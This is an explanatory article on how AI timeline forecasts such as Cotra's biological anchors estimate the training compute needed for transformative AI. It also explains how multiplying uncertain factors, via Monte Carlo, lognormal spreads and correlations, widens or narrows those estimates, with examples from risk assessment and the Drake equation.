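# How multiplying uncertain factors spreads estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI

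## Compute requirements and the forecasts built on them

Several well-known forecasts of human-level AI start from its compute requirement, the number of calculations a computer would have to perform to train such a system. The forecaster estimates this number, then estimates the year in which some developer could pay for that many calculations. Nobody had built such a system when the main forecasters wrote, so they estimated its compute requirement by multiplying quantities about which they had at least some evidence, such as the computing power of a brain, the size of a model and the length of a training episode. Each of those is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

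Much of this work comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the rate of calculation that would be enough to do what a brain does. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used that rate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to produce a probability distribution for the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, working with Tamay Besiroglu, published the Direct Approach, which bounds the requirement using scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric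 Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, simulates how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, coded Davidson's model and ran his simulations, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. It also built its own forecasting model on Barnett and Besiroglu's bound.

Most of the later work relies on Cotra's estimate. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

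### Operations, training and running

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a machine. Estimates of the brain's computing speed are in FLOP/s and training requirements are in FLOP, so a forecaster has to multiply a brain estimate by a length of time to get a training requirement.

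The literature writes large numbers in a shorthand in which 1e14 means a 1 followed by 14 zeros and 3e14 means three times that. Carlsmith put the speed of the V100, a data-centre chip that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 1e14 FLOP/s. At full speed the chip would finish a job of 1e19 FLOP in 1e5 seconds, a little over a day. Real computers seldom run at full speed, and Carlsmith warns that memory and the time needed to move numbers around often slow a calculation more than the arithmetic does. He leaves those limits out to isolate the arithmetic.

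Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses the example of a developer training a neural network to tell dogs from cats. The developer feeds the network a labelled photograph, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures, then repeats this for a million pictures. Running the trained network on a new picture takes a single pass. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, Carlsmith cites about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and about 1e19 FLOP to train the network, a ratio of a billion.

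Older forecasts, including the classic ones by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, predicted when a computer as powerful as the brain would exist or become cheap, but did not account for training. Cotra told Filan that a machine able to run a brain-sized program is of little use until somebody finds the program, and that these forecasts underestimated the computation needed to find it. Training is the search for that program, and Cotra tries to estimate how much computation it takes.

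An estimate of the compute requirement needs a date because algorithms improve, so the FLOP needed to reach the same performance fall over time. Forecasters therefore state the requirement for the algorithms of a given year, usually 2020. No researcher in 2020 had anything like the compute in question or any practice in using it, so Davidson defines the requirement as the amount of compute with which the experts of 2020 could have trained the system, given roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Cotra grants her researchers the same period. The definition also assumes that some finite amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 methods, which Davidson lists among the limitations of his framework. Readers who think that human-level AI needs a fundamentally new idea will reject this assumption, and with it any estimate of the requirement.

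### From a requirement to a year

Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to Cotra's report separates her forecast into the amount of compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and the probability that somebody can afford that much compute in a given year.

The affordability step uses a quantity called effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference year. Davidson's illustration is that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. The effective compute in the largest training run is then itself a product:

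effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In the version summarised in Epoch AI's guide, Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. Together, these rates make affordable effective compute grow about tenfold every two and a half years, so a developer four orders of magnitude short of the requirement would close the gap in roughly ten years. Cotra limited this growth by capping spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and having hardware prices level off after six orders of magnitude of improvement.

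Karnofsky describes the forecast date as the point when AI developers can afford the training run. He estimated that, at the prices of the time, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. In the forecast, compute gets cheaper and budgets grow over decades until a developer could pay for the run.

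Because the compute requirement is a distribution, the forecast gives a probability for each year, equal to the share of the distribution below what a developer can afford by then. For Cotra this came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. The remaining 22% includes the 10% she reserved for a requirement above anything her methods would predict. These are probabilities that the compute is affordable, which she used as a proxy for the technology's arrival. She told Filan that a shortage of training data or environments could delay the technology, and that a collection of specialised models could bring it sooner.

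Cotra says she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the trends in hardware costs, spending and efficiency. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives this as one reason to disagree with her about the trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps her requirement but replaces her trends with figures inferred from a forecasting tournament. The superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) were more pessimistic about all three trends, and using their figures moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, however, reports a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

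### Why forecasters multiply

The main advantage of estimating compute as a product of factors is that it replaces one unanswerable question with several that people can debate. Most experts would have no basis for directly estimating how many FLOP it takes to train a transformative model, but neuroscientists have measurements of how often synapses fire. Critics can also say which factor they think is wrong.

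Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation is about 1e15 FLOP/s. A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. A common objection is that this count misses computation inside neurons, which may be substantial. Cotra replied to Filan that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside each neuron would have to be more than a thousand times the computation at each synapse to dominate the total. Many people disagree with this reply, but the disagreement is now about how much computation happens inside neurons.

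Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by the time a person takes to grow from infancy to peak productivity, about a billion seconds (32 years), to get 1e24 FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, and Cotra doubted that so little compute would be enough.

The toy estimate below has three lines and follows the style of Cotra's more elaborate calculations. It uses the subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, Cotra's example is the time it needs to process three or four words, since people read about that many per second. The values are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

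| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e15 |
| Subjective seconds in one training episode | 1e3 |
| Training episodes needed | 1e12 |
| Product: FLOP to train the model | 1e30 |

Multiplying numbers in this notation means adding the exponents, and 15 + 3 + 12 = 30.

Now suppose the forecaster knows each value only to within a factor of ten in either direction. The true requirement is then 1e27 FLOP if all three are ten times too high, and 1e33 if all three are ten times too low. Three modest-looking uncertainties combine into a millionfold range, so a training run that costs a million dollars at the bottom costs a trillion at the top. Both ends are rather unlikely, because each needs three errors in the same direction. To calculate how unlikely, the forecaster has to treat the inputs as probability distributions.

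### Monte Carlo propagation

The usual method is Monte Carlo propagation, which uses many random trials instead of algebra. For the toy estimate, it works as follows.

1. Draw one random value for each factor. The forecaster first has to choose a distribution for each, and here a bell curve on the exponent will do, centred on 15, 3 and 12, with 90% of draws within one unit of the centre. (A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution.)
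2. Multiply the three values and write down the product.
3. Repeat many thousands of times.
4. Sort the products from smallest to largest. The one in the middle is the median. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% interval.

Five invented trials show what the computer's list looks like. Each entry is an exponent, so 15.4 stands for 10^15.4, or about 2.5e15.

| Trial | FLOP per subjective second | Seconds per episode | Episodes | Product |
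|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 3.3 | 12.9 | 31.4 |

Sorted, the products run 29.3, 29.5, 30.2, 31.0, 31.4, and the median is 30.2, or about 1.6e30 FLOP. With many thousands of trials the median settles at 1e30 and the 90% interval at about 2e28 to 5e31. That is some three and a half orders of magnitude, against six between the extreme corners. The interval is narrower because a high draw for one factor often meets a low draw for another, as in trial 4, where a short episode offsets a large number of episodes. (In the algebra, the variances of the logarithms add, and the widths do not.)

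The narrower interval depends on the computer drawing the three values independently. If they always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would stretch back to the full 1e27 to 1e33, and the range of forecast dates would widen with it. Running ten million trials shows more exactly what follows from the distributions the forecaster chose in the first step, but it adds no information about AI. If those distributions are too narrow, the answer will be too. Forecasters choose distributions for quantities like these mostly by judgement. Carlsmith, for example, describes his own probabilities as subjective levels of confidence.

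The results usually appear on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the quantity by ten. The toy interval runs from about a fiftieth of the median to about 50 times the median, so it looks symmetrical on this axis. In plain FLOP, 98% of its width lies above the median. The average of the draws is nearly 2e31, some 19 times the median, because a few enormous products pull it up, so the median is the safer summary of the middle.

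Davidson's simulation of the time from 20% to 100% automation produces a distribution with the same shape. Its 10th percentile is 0.8 years, its median is 2.9 and its 90th percentile is 12.5. In years, the 90th percentile is more than four times as far from the median as the 10th is. The two sides are close as ratios, since the median is 3.6 times the 10th percentile and the 90th percentile is 4.3 times the median. The range from 0.8 to 12.5 years is an 80% interval, which leaves out one trial in ten at each end. A 90% interval from the same simulation would be wider.

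## Probability theory: what multiplication does to uncertainty

The 90% interval of the toy estimate was narrower than the gap between its extreme corners because of a rule about sums. The exponents that add up when factors multiply are logarithms. If R is the compute requirement and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the three factors, then

log R = log X₁ + log X₂ + log X₃

All logarithms here are to base 10, so one unit is one order of magnitude.

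### Why variances add

Statisticians measure uncertainty by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a draw and the average. A quantity's spread, in OOMs, is the standard deviation of its logarithm. If the logarithm follows a bell curve, 90% of draws fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so a 90% interval is 3.29 times as wide as the spread. Each factor in the toy estimate had a 90% interval two OOMs wide, so its spread was 0.61 OOMs.

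When you multiply independent factors, the variances of their exponents (the squared standard deviations) add, but the standard deviations do not. Suppose that in one trial the first exponent is d₁ above its average and the second is d₂ above its average. Their sum is off by d₁ + d₂, and the square of that error is d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. Over many trials, the first two terms average out to the two variances. The last term averages to zero if the factors are independent, because d₂ then averages zero whatever value d₁ takes. Three independent factors whose exponents each have a standard deviation of 0.61 therefore give a product whose exponent has a standard deviation of 0.61 × √3, or 1.05. Its 90% interval is 3.5 OOMs wide, which matches the simulation.

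This holds for inputs of any shape, provided their logarithms have a finite variance. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms of comparable size tends towards a bell curve even if the individual terms don't follow one, so a product of many comparable independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. If every factor is lognormal, the product is exactly lognormal, even with only two.

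The incubation periods of many diseases follow lognormal distributions, as do the concentrations of many elements in rock. These distributions describe variation between patients or rock samples, so scientists can check them by collecting more data. The compute needed for human-level AI with a given year's algorithms has one true value. Its distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that value, so the forecaster cannot check it by collecting more samples.

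Real estimates add two complications, since some factors enter as powers and some have related errors. If R = X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … and so on, the general formula is

Var(log R) = Σ aᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the spread of factor i, and aᵢ is its power, which is 1 if the factor multiplies, −1 if it divides and 2 if it enters squared. The correlation between the logarithms of factors i and j is rᵢⱼ, which ranges from −1 to 1. The second sum counts each pair once and is the average of the cross term 2d₁d₂, which averaged to zero for independent factors.

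Dividing by an uncertain factor adds as much variance as multiplying by it, because the variance formula squares the exponent, which removes the minus sign. Squaring a factor doubles its spread, so if the compute requirement grew with the square of the model's size, a 2-OOM interval for size would contribute a 4-OOM interval to the requirement. Correlations can increase or decrease the variance, depending on the sign of aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment*, a study of methods for adding up a product's environmental impact, finds that ignoring correlations can overstate or understate the variance, and that an analyst can predict which.

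### Four factors with the same intervals

Every row below multiplies the same four factors, each with a 90% interval two orders of magnitude wide. Only the correlation between the factors changes from row to row.

| Correlation in every pair | Variance of log R, as a multiple of one factor's | 90% interval of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 4.0 OOMs |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 OOMs |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.3 OOMs |
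| 1 | 16 | 8.0 OOMs |

The variance of ten in the third row is the sum of four for the factors themselves and twice 0.5 for each of the six pairs. Each exponent can be treated as the sum of a common part, which is the same for all four factors, and a private part, each with half of the variance. The private parts partly cancel, but the common part is added four times with the same sign, so its variance is multiplied by 16 and makes up eight of the ten units. Adding more factors doesn't average it away. The common part could be a belief that affects several inputs, or the forecaster's general optimism.

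Some people skip the simulation and multiply the four low ends together, then the four high ends. This gives a range of 8 OOMs, the same as perfect correlation, and greatly overstates the spread if the factors are independent. The product of the low ends is four OOMs below the median, or 3.29 standard deviations, since the product's standard deviation is only 1.22 OOMs. An independent product falls that low about once in 2,000 trials, so the forecaster has calculated a 99.9% interval and labelled it a 90% interval. With nine such factors, the product would fall as low as the product of the low ends about once in 2.5 million trials. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) described this effect in risk assessment, where analysts who multiplied a cautious upper estimate of every input got a far more extreme percentile of the risk than they had chosen for the inputs.

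Risk assessors estimate the harm from a pollutant by multiplying quantities such as its concentration and a person's intake. In the 1990s, many of them were moving from worst-case figures to Monte Carlo simulation. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) describes the worst-case approach as often strongly biased, but warns that simulation can be overly optimistic when the analyst has no information about correlations. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty* (1992), Smith, Ryan and Evans used error formulas for normal and lognormal inputs to help analysts judge when they could safely ignore correlations.

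For n factors with equal spreads and a common correlation r, the general formula implies that correlation widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r). A correlation of 0.1 widens the interval by 5% for two factors, 14% for four and 38% for ten. A forecaster can reasonably neglect weak correlations when multiplying a few factors, but not when multiplying many.

Estimating the correlations is harder than using them. Clemen and Reilly (1999) tested ways of eliciting them from people with methods that decision analysts already use. Even a good value for r doesn't determine how factors behave at the extremes, where two factors with an overall correlation of 0.5 can still move almost perfectly together. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (1999) reports that the algorithm an analyst chooses for building correlation into a simulation can change the results substantially.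 This choice affects the tails of the distribution but not the variance formula.

### The expected requirement

A lognormal distribution with its exponent centred on m has a median of 10^m and a mean of 10^(m + 1.15s²), where s is the spread in OOMs and 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The online comment *One weird trick for estimating the expectation of Lognormally distributed random variables* recommends this version of the formula for quick estimates. It gives the example of a quantity with a median of 10 and a spread of one OOM, which has a mean of about 141.

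Because the spread enters squared, the gap between mean and median grows very quickly.

| Spread | 90% interval | Mean divided by median | Share of draws above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2 OOMs | 2.7 | 24% |
| 1.22 | 4 OOMs | 50 | 8% |
| 2 | 6.6 OOMs | 40,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 9.9 OOMs | 2 × 10^10 | 0.03% |

The second row shows the four independent factors. A forecaster with this distribution thinks the expected compute requirement is 92% likely to be too high. At a spread of three OOMs and a median of 1e30 FLOP, the expected requirement is 2e40 FLOP, and the forecaster's odds that the true requirement is lower are more than 3,000 to 1.

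The average also depends on which ratio is averaged. Suppose a developer has a budget of 1e30 FLOP, and the requirement has this median and spread. On average, a training run requires 20 billion times the budget, yet the budget also covers an average of 20 billion training runs. Both averages are correct. The chance that the budget covers one run is 50%, and this chance, rather than either average, matters for whether anyone has enough compute to train the system. The mean requirement would be useful to someone who had to supply compute for many independent projects of this kind and wanted to know the total.

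Simulation makes the mean look more trustworthy than it is. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, by Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, studies this problem for lognormally distributed electric currents through very thin insulating layers. When the distribution is broad, the largest draw tends to dominate the sum, and the average typically falls short of the true mean unless the number of draws is very large. At a spread of three OOMs, half of the mean comes from products more than 20 OOMs above the median, which turn up about once in 400 billion trials. A simulation with ten million trials would almost certainly contain none of them, and its average would typically be more than ten times too low. The simulation's median would be accurate to within 0.01 OOMs.

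### When the result is not lognormal

The central limit theorem requires terms of comparable size. If three factors have a spread of 0.61 and a fourth has a spread of 3, the product has a spread of 3.18, and the fourth factor accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. The product's distribution then has roughly the same shape as that factor's. Knowing the other three factors perfectly would only reduce the spread to 3, so research on them would barely narrow the estimate.

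Some forecasters describe a factor as log-uniform, meaning they give equal probability to every order of magnitude within a range and none to anything outside it. The spread is the width of the range divided by √12, so a range of 2 OOMs has a spread of 0.58. The product of several comparable log-uniform factors is close to a bell curve in the middle, but it has hard limits, so its extreme tails are too thin.

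Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) concluded in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* that the choice of distribution shapes for the inputs probably affects the result more than whether correlations are included, but this depends on the shapes. Making the four factors above log-uniform with the same 90% intervals widens the product's interval from 4.0 OOMs to 4.2, while a correlation of 0.5 widens it to 6.3.

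Skewed factors can also make the interval asymmetric. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a factor is at least 1e3, thinks it is probably not much more, and gives each further order of magnitude about 37% of the probability of the one before. The exponent then has a standard deviation of one. The product of four independent factors of this kind has a 90% interval that extends 2.3 OOMs below the median and 4.1 above it. The variance formula still gives the right variance, but multiplying the standard deviation by 1.645 no longer gives the right percentiles. Each factor, and so the product, has an infinite mean, because each further order of magnitude makes a value ten times larger but only 2.7 times less likely. Whether the expected compute requirement is finite can therefore depend on the shape the forecaster chooses for a tail about which nobody has any evidence.

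The formula also assumes that the powers are known, but they often aren't, for example when a forecaster extrapolates a trend of the form "the requirement grows as model size to the power a". Say the target model is 1,000 to 100,000 times larger than any the forecaster has data on (a 90% interval from 3 to 5 OOMs), and a is 1.5. The 90% interval for the growth in the requirement is then 3 OOMs wide. If a is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1 to 2, the width becomes about 5 OOMs. An error in the power has a larger effect the further the forecaster extrapolates.

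### The Drake equation

Astronomers had a similar problem long before AI forecasters did. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect, as a product of seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use it choose a single best guess for each factor. They often get a large N and then wonder why we haven't detected any civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

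In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. Their toy model multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10^-44. When they drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty in 21% of trials. The mean number of civilisations is 100 either way, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. With random factors, however, the median is only about 9, and a large part of the distribution lies below 1.

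For the real equation, they made six of the factors log-uniform, with ranges from one to eight OOMs wide. They based the other factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, on a rate with a standard deviation of 50 OOMs. Much of that spread comes from an uncertain exponent. In the models they discuss, the rate at which a working molecule forms by chance falls exponentially with its size, so moderate uncertainty about the size makes the rate extremely uncertain. The variances of the six log-uniform factors add up to about 7, compared with 2,500 for the rate at which life begins.

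In their simulation the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. There is a 52% probability that N is below 1 and a 38% probability that it is below 10^-10, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe. The distribution of N is not lognormal because the fraction of planets with life cannot exceed one. The upper half of the distribution for the rate therefore gives fractions close to one, while the lower half gives fractions spread over tens of orders of magnitude.

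Critics can object that the authors chose the 50 OOMs themselves. The result does depend heavily on that choice, since the probability that N is below 1 was still 41% when they fixed every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature. When they instead drew each factor at random from values that earlier researchers had published, the probability was 30%. Their main results treat the factors as independent, and the two sources of correlation they tried had only modest effects.

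The compute forecasts are less extreme, and none of their factors is close to 50 OOMs wide. But Cotra's main calculations also multiply a few factors, and their means and medians differ for the same reason.

### Does splitting an estimate create spread?

A sceptic may suspect that the width of these forecasts is an artefact of the method. If a forecaster gives each factor an interval 2 OOMs wide out of habit, the product of four independent factors has an interval 4 OOMs wide. Splitting the same quantity into nine such factors widens the interval to 6 OOMs, and splitting it into sixteen widens it to 8, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

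Splitting a quantity into more factors widens the estimate if the forecaster gives each factor a habitual margin, but not if the margins are consistent with what the forecaster knows about the total. For example, the number of synapses in a brain equals the number of neurons times the average number of synapses per neuron. Suppose a forecaster knows the total to within an interval of one order of magnitude (OOM), but gives each of the two factors an interval of two OOMs and multiplies them as if they were independent. The result is 2.8 OOMs wide, which discards information the forecaster already had. Those margins are consistent with the total only if the two factors have a correlation of about −0.9, so that a high count of neurons nearly always goes with a low count of synapses on each. To split a 4-OOM total into sixteen equal, independent factors, a forecaster would have to give each an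 interval of just one OOM.

But forecasters rarely know the total independently. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether estimating the parts improves on guessing the total directly. They asked 280 people to estimate quantities that the researchers could look up. Some participants guessed each total, and others guessed its parts, which the researchers then multiplied. Splitting helped on five of the six problems with very large answers, usually by a lot. For the world's yearly wheat harvest in bushels, the typical error fell from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of people's answers shrank from 3.3 OOMs to 0.9.

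Splitting mostly made estimates of smaller quantities worse. The typical error for the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, and the gap between the quartiles widened from 1.0 to 2.1 OOM. People were as unsure of each part as of the total, and their errors in the parts were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the total is large and very uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate. The compute needed for human-level AI is clearly large and very uncertain, but whether each factor is easier to estimate is open to dispute.

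Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), however, asked people for whole probability distributions in *Divide and conquer?* and found that splitting a question into parts did not significantly improve the medians or the calibration (how often the truth fell where people's probabilities implied it should). People who guessed directly tended to guess too low, and those who worked through parts tended to guess too high. If this carried over to compute requirements, multiplying factors would overestimate the compute needed and make the forecast dates too late, but the study asked about almanac facts, so applying it to compute requirements is a large extrapolation.

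The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds weak evidence both for and against a related practice, estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Critics say this reliably gives answers that are too low. Their objection does not apply directly to compute estimates, because a probability cannot exceed one, so adding a step can never raise the product, whereas a factor in a compute estimate can raise or lower it.

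The error margins people habitually give also seem to be too narrow more often than too wide. In MacGregor and Armstrong's study, people who guessed directly thought on average that 39% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who broke the problem into parts expected 33% and got 9%.

MacGregor and Armstrong's question about car accidents in the United States shows that a narrow range can mislead. The true number was about 24 million a year, but three-quarters of the direct guesses were below roughly 1.5 million, and the gap between the quartiles was 1.2 OOMs. Breaking the question into parts widened the gap to 1.7 OOMs, but the wider range contained the true number, and the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 2. They still advise analysts to compare the two ranges and use the direct method if its range is narrower, which would have led to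 the worse answer here.

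## Judged estimates multiplied: the neural network and genome anchors

Cotra's main calculation works like the toy estimate but has more inputs. In Part 3 of her report, Cotra writes it as

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before a developer can tell whether a change to the model helped. F × H is therefore the computation in one training example. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of model parameters. The constants K and α describe how fast that number grows.

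Cotra uses this formula for four of her six anchors, the biological quantities from which she estimates the compute requirement. For the three neural network anchors, she assumes that the model uses roughly as much computation as a brain and has as many parameters as an ordinary neural network that uses that much. These three anchors differ only in H. For the genome anchor, she assumes that the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

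| Input | Central value (neural network anchors) | Uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1e16 FLOP per subjective second | Several OOMs either way | Brain estimate, plus one OOM |
| P | 3e14 parameters | Same as F | F, minus 1.5 OOMs |
| H | 32 seconds, 8.8 hours or 1 year | 3 OOMs for each anchor | Judgement |
| K | 1,700 | Broad | Data used to train existing models, and theory |
| α | 0.8 | Broad, including values above 1 | Data used to train existing models, and theory |

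### The brain's speed

F starts from the brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, which is itself the result of a multiplication. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith multiplies 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 times a second, and by the 1 to 100 FLOP needed to model the effect of one firing at one synapse. The low ends give 1e13 FLOP/s and the high ends give 1e17. Simple models of a synapse need only about 1 FLOP per firing, and he extends the range to 100 to allow for complications. The same total range also covers modelling when the neurons fire, for which he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 1e11 neurons.

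If Carlsmith's three ranges were independent 90% intervals, the 90% interval for their product would be about 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) wide. His range is 4 OOMs wide, but he doesn't claim that it is a 90% interval, and the three factors are not the only source of uncertainty. The formula also leaves out other kinds of signalling in the brain, which he thinks add little.

Carlsmith's other methods show how much the answer depends on the method. One starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 1e9 calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. To scale up to the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplies these figures by 1e3 to 1e6, depending on whether he scales by mass, energy use, synapses or something else.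 This gives 1e12 to 1e15 from Moravec's figure and 1e16 to 1e20 from the neural networks. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight because nobody knows how much of the networks' computation is necessary and because the retina is an unusual part of the brain.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is required below 10%. Both statements fit a bell curve on the exponent with its median at 15 and 10% of its probability above 21, which has a spread of 4.7 OOMs, but they also fit a much narrower one. Cotra's distribution for the brain is narrower. She told Filan that it has "a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty".

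Carlsmith also estimates how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough for a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. On the other hand, he warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

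### From a brain to a model

Cotra thinks a transformative model might need more or less computation to run than a brain does. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still transform the economy, which she thinks might save one order of magnitude (OOM). But engineers usually do worse than evolution. Cameras have fewer megapixels than eyes and take more energy to make, and solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. In a brief comparison, her colleague Paul Christiano found that human technologies typically use 1 to 3 OOMs more energy to run than their natural counterparts. Cotra took the net effect to be an increase of one OOM, so she centred F on 1e16.

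Cotra allowed about 3 OOMs on either side for how much larger or smaller the model might be than the brain, in addition to her uncertainty about the brain itself. If both margins are 90% intervals, and "a couple of orders of magnitude" means two on either side, the two spreads are 1.8 and 1.2 OOMs, which together give F a spread of about 2.2 OOMs. She doesn't state this number, but it fits her other figures fairly well, as shown below.

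*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) criticises Cotra for basing all her anchors on one "relatively narrowly-specified" estimate of the brain's computation. The four anchors discussed here do share the same F, so if F is too high, all four are too high, and averaging them doesn't help. Her central argument is narrowly specified, since it comes down to about one FLOP per synapse per second, but the distribution she put around it is wide. Its spread of 2.2 OOMs means a 90% interval of about 7 OOMs.

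### From speed to number of parameters

Cotra derives P from F by estimating how many FLOP a model does per parameter per second. Typical neural networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. She estimates that a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second and checks this against human speeds. Synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second.

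Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She favours the high end of the ratio because she thinks developers would try to keep the number of parameters low to reduce the training data needed. "For simplicity", she gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 OOMs, a ratio of about 30. This puts the centre at 3e14 parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.

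At this step, the calculation drops the 4-OOM range for the ratio and treats the ratio as known. If the range were a 90% interval, the omitted uncertainty would have a spread of 1.2 OOMs. Including it would add only about 0.1 OOMs to the spread of the compute requirement, because variances add and F already contributes much more.

### Horizon length

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

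The horizon depends on what the model has to learn. If a developer trains a model to answer customer service calls, the horizon is at most the length of a call, since by then the developer can tell whether the customer was satisfied. Cotra expects it to be much shorter, because most of the training goes into producing sensible English, and the next few words are usually enough to tell whether a sentence makes sense. OpenAI's system for playing the video game DOTA learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

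Cotra argues for long horizons because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, is far less efficient than that. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 subjective years of text and was still much less useful than a person at nearly all language work. Developers may therefore have to train a model to be good at learning (meta-learning). Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting for it over many generations, each lasting months or years. If a developer also has to run each model for a long subjective time to find out which of two learns better, one data point could span a subjective year or more.

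This could be wrong in several ways. People could reward a model for steps they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. The model could learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, or the long-horizon skills could be simple enough to need few examples. Cotra thinks developers will get better at these techniques, so a short horizon is more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her calculation doesn't include this trend.

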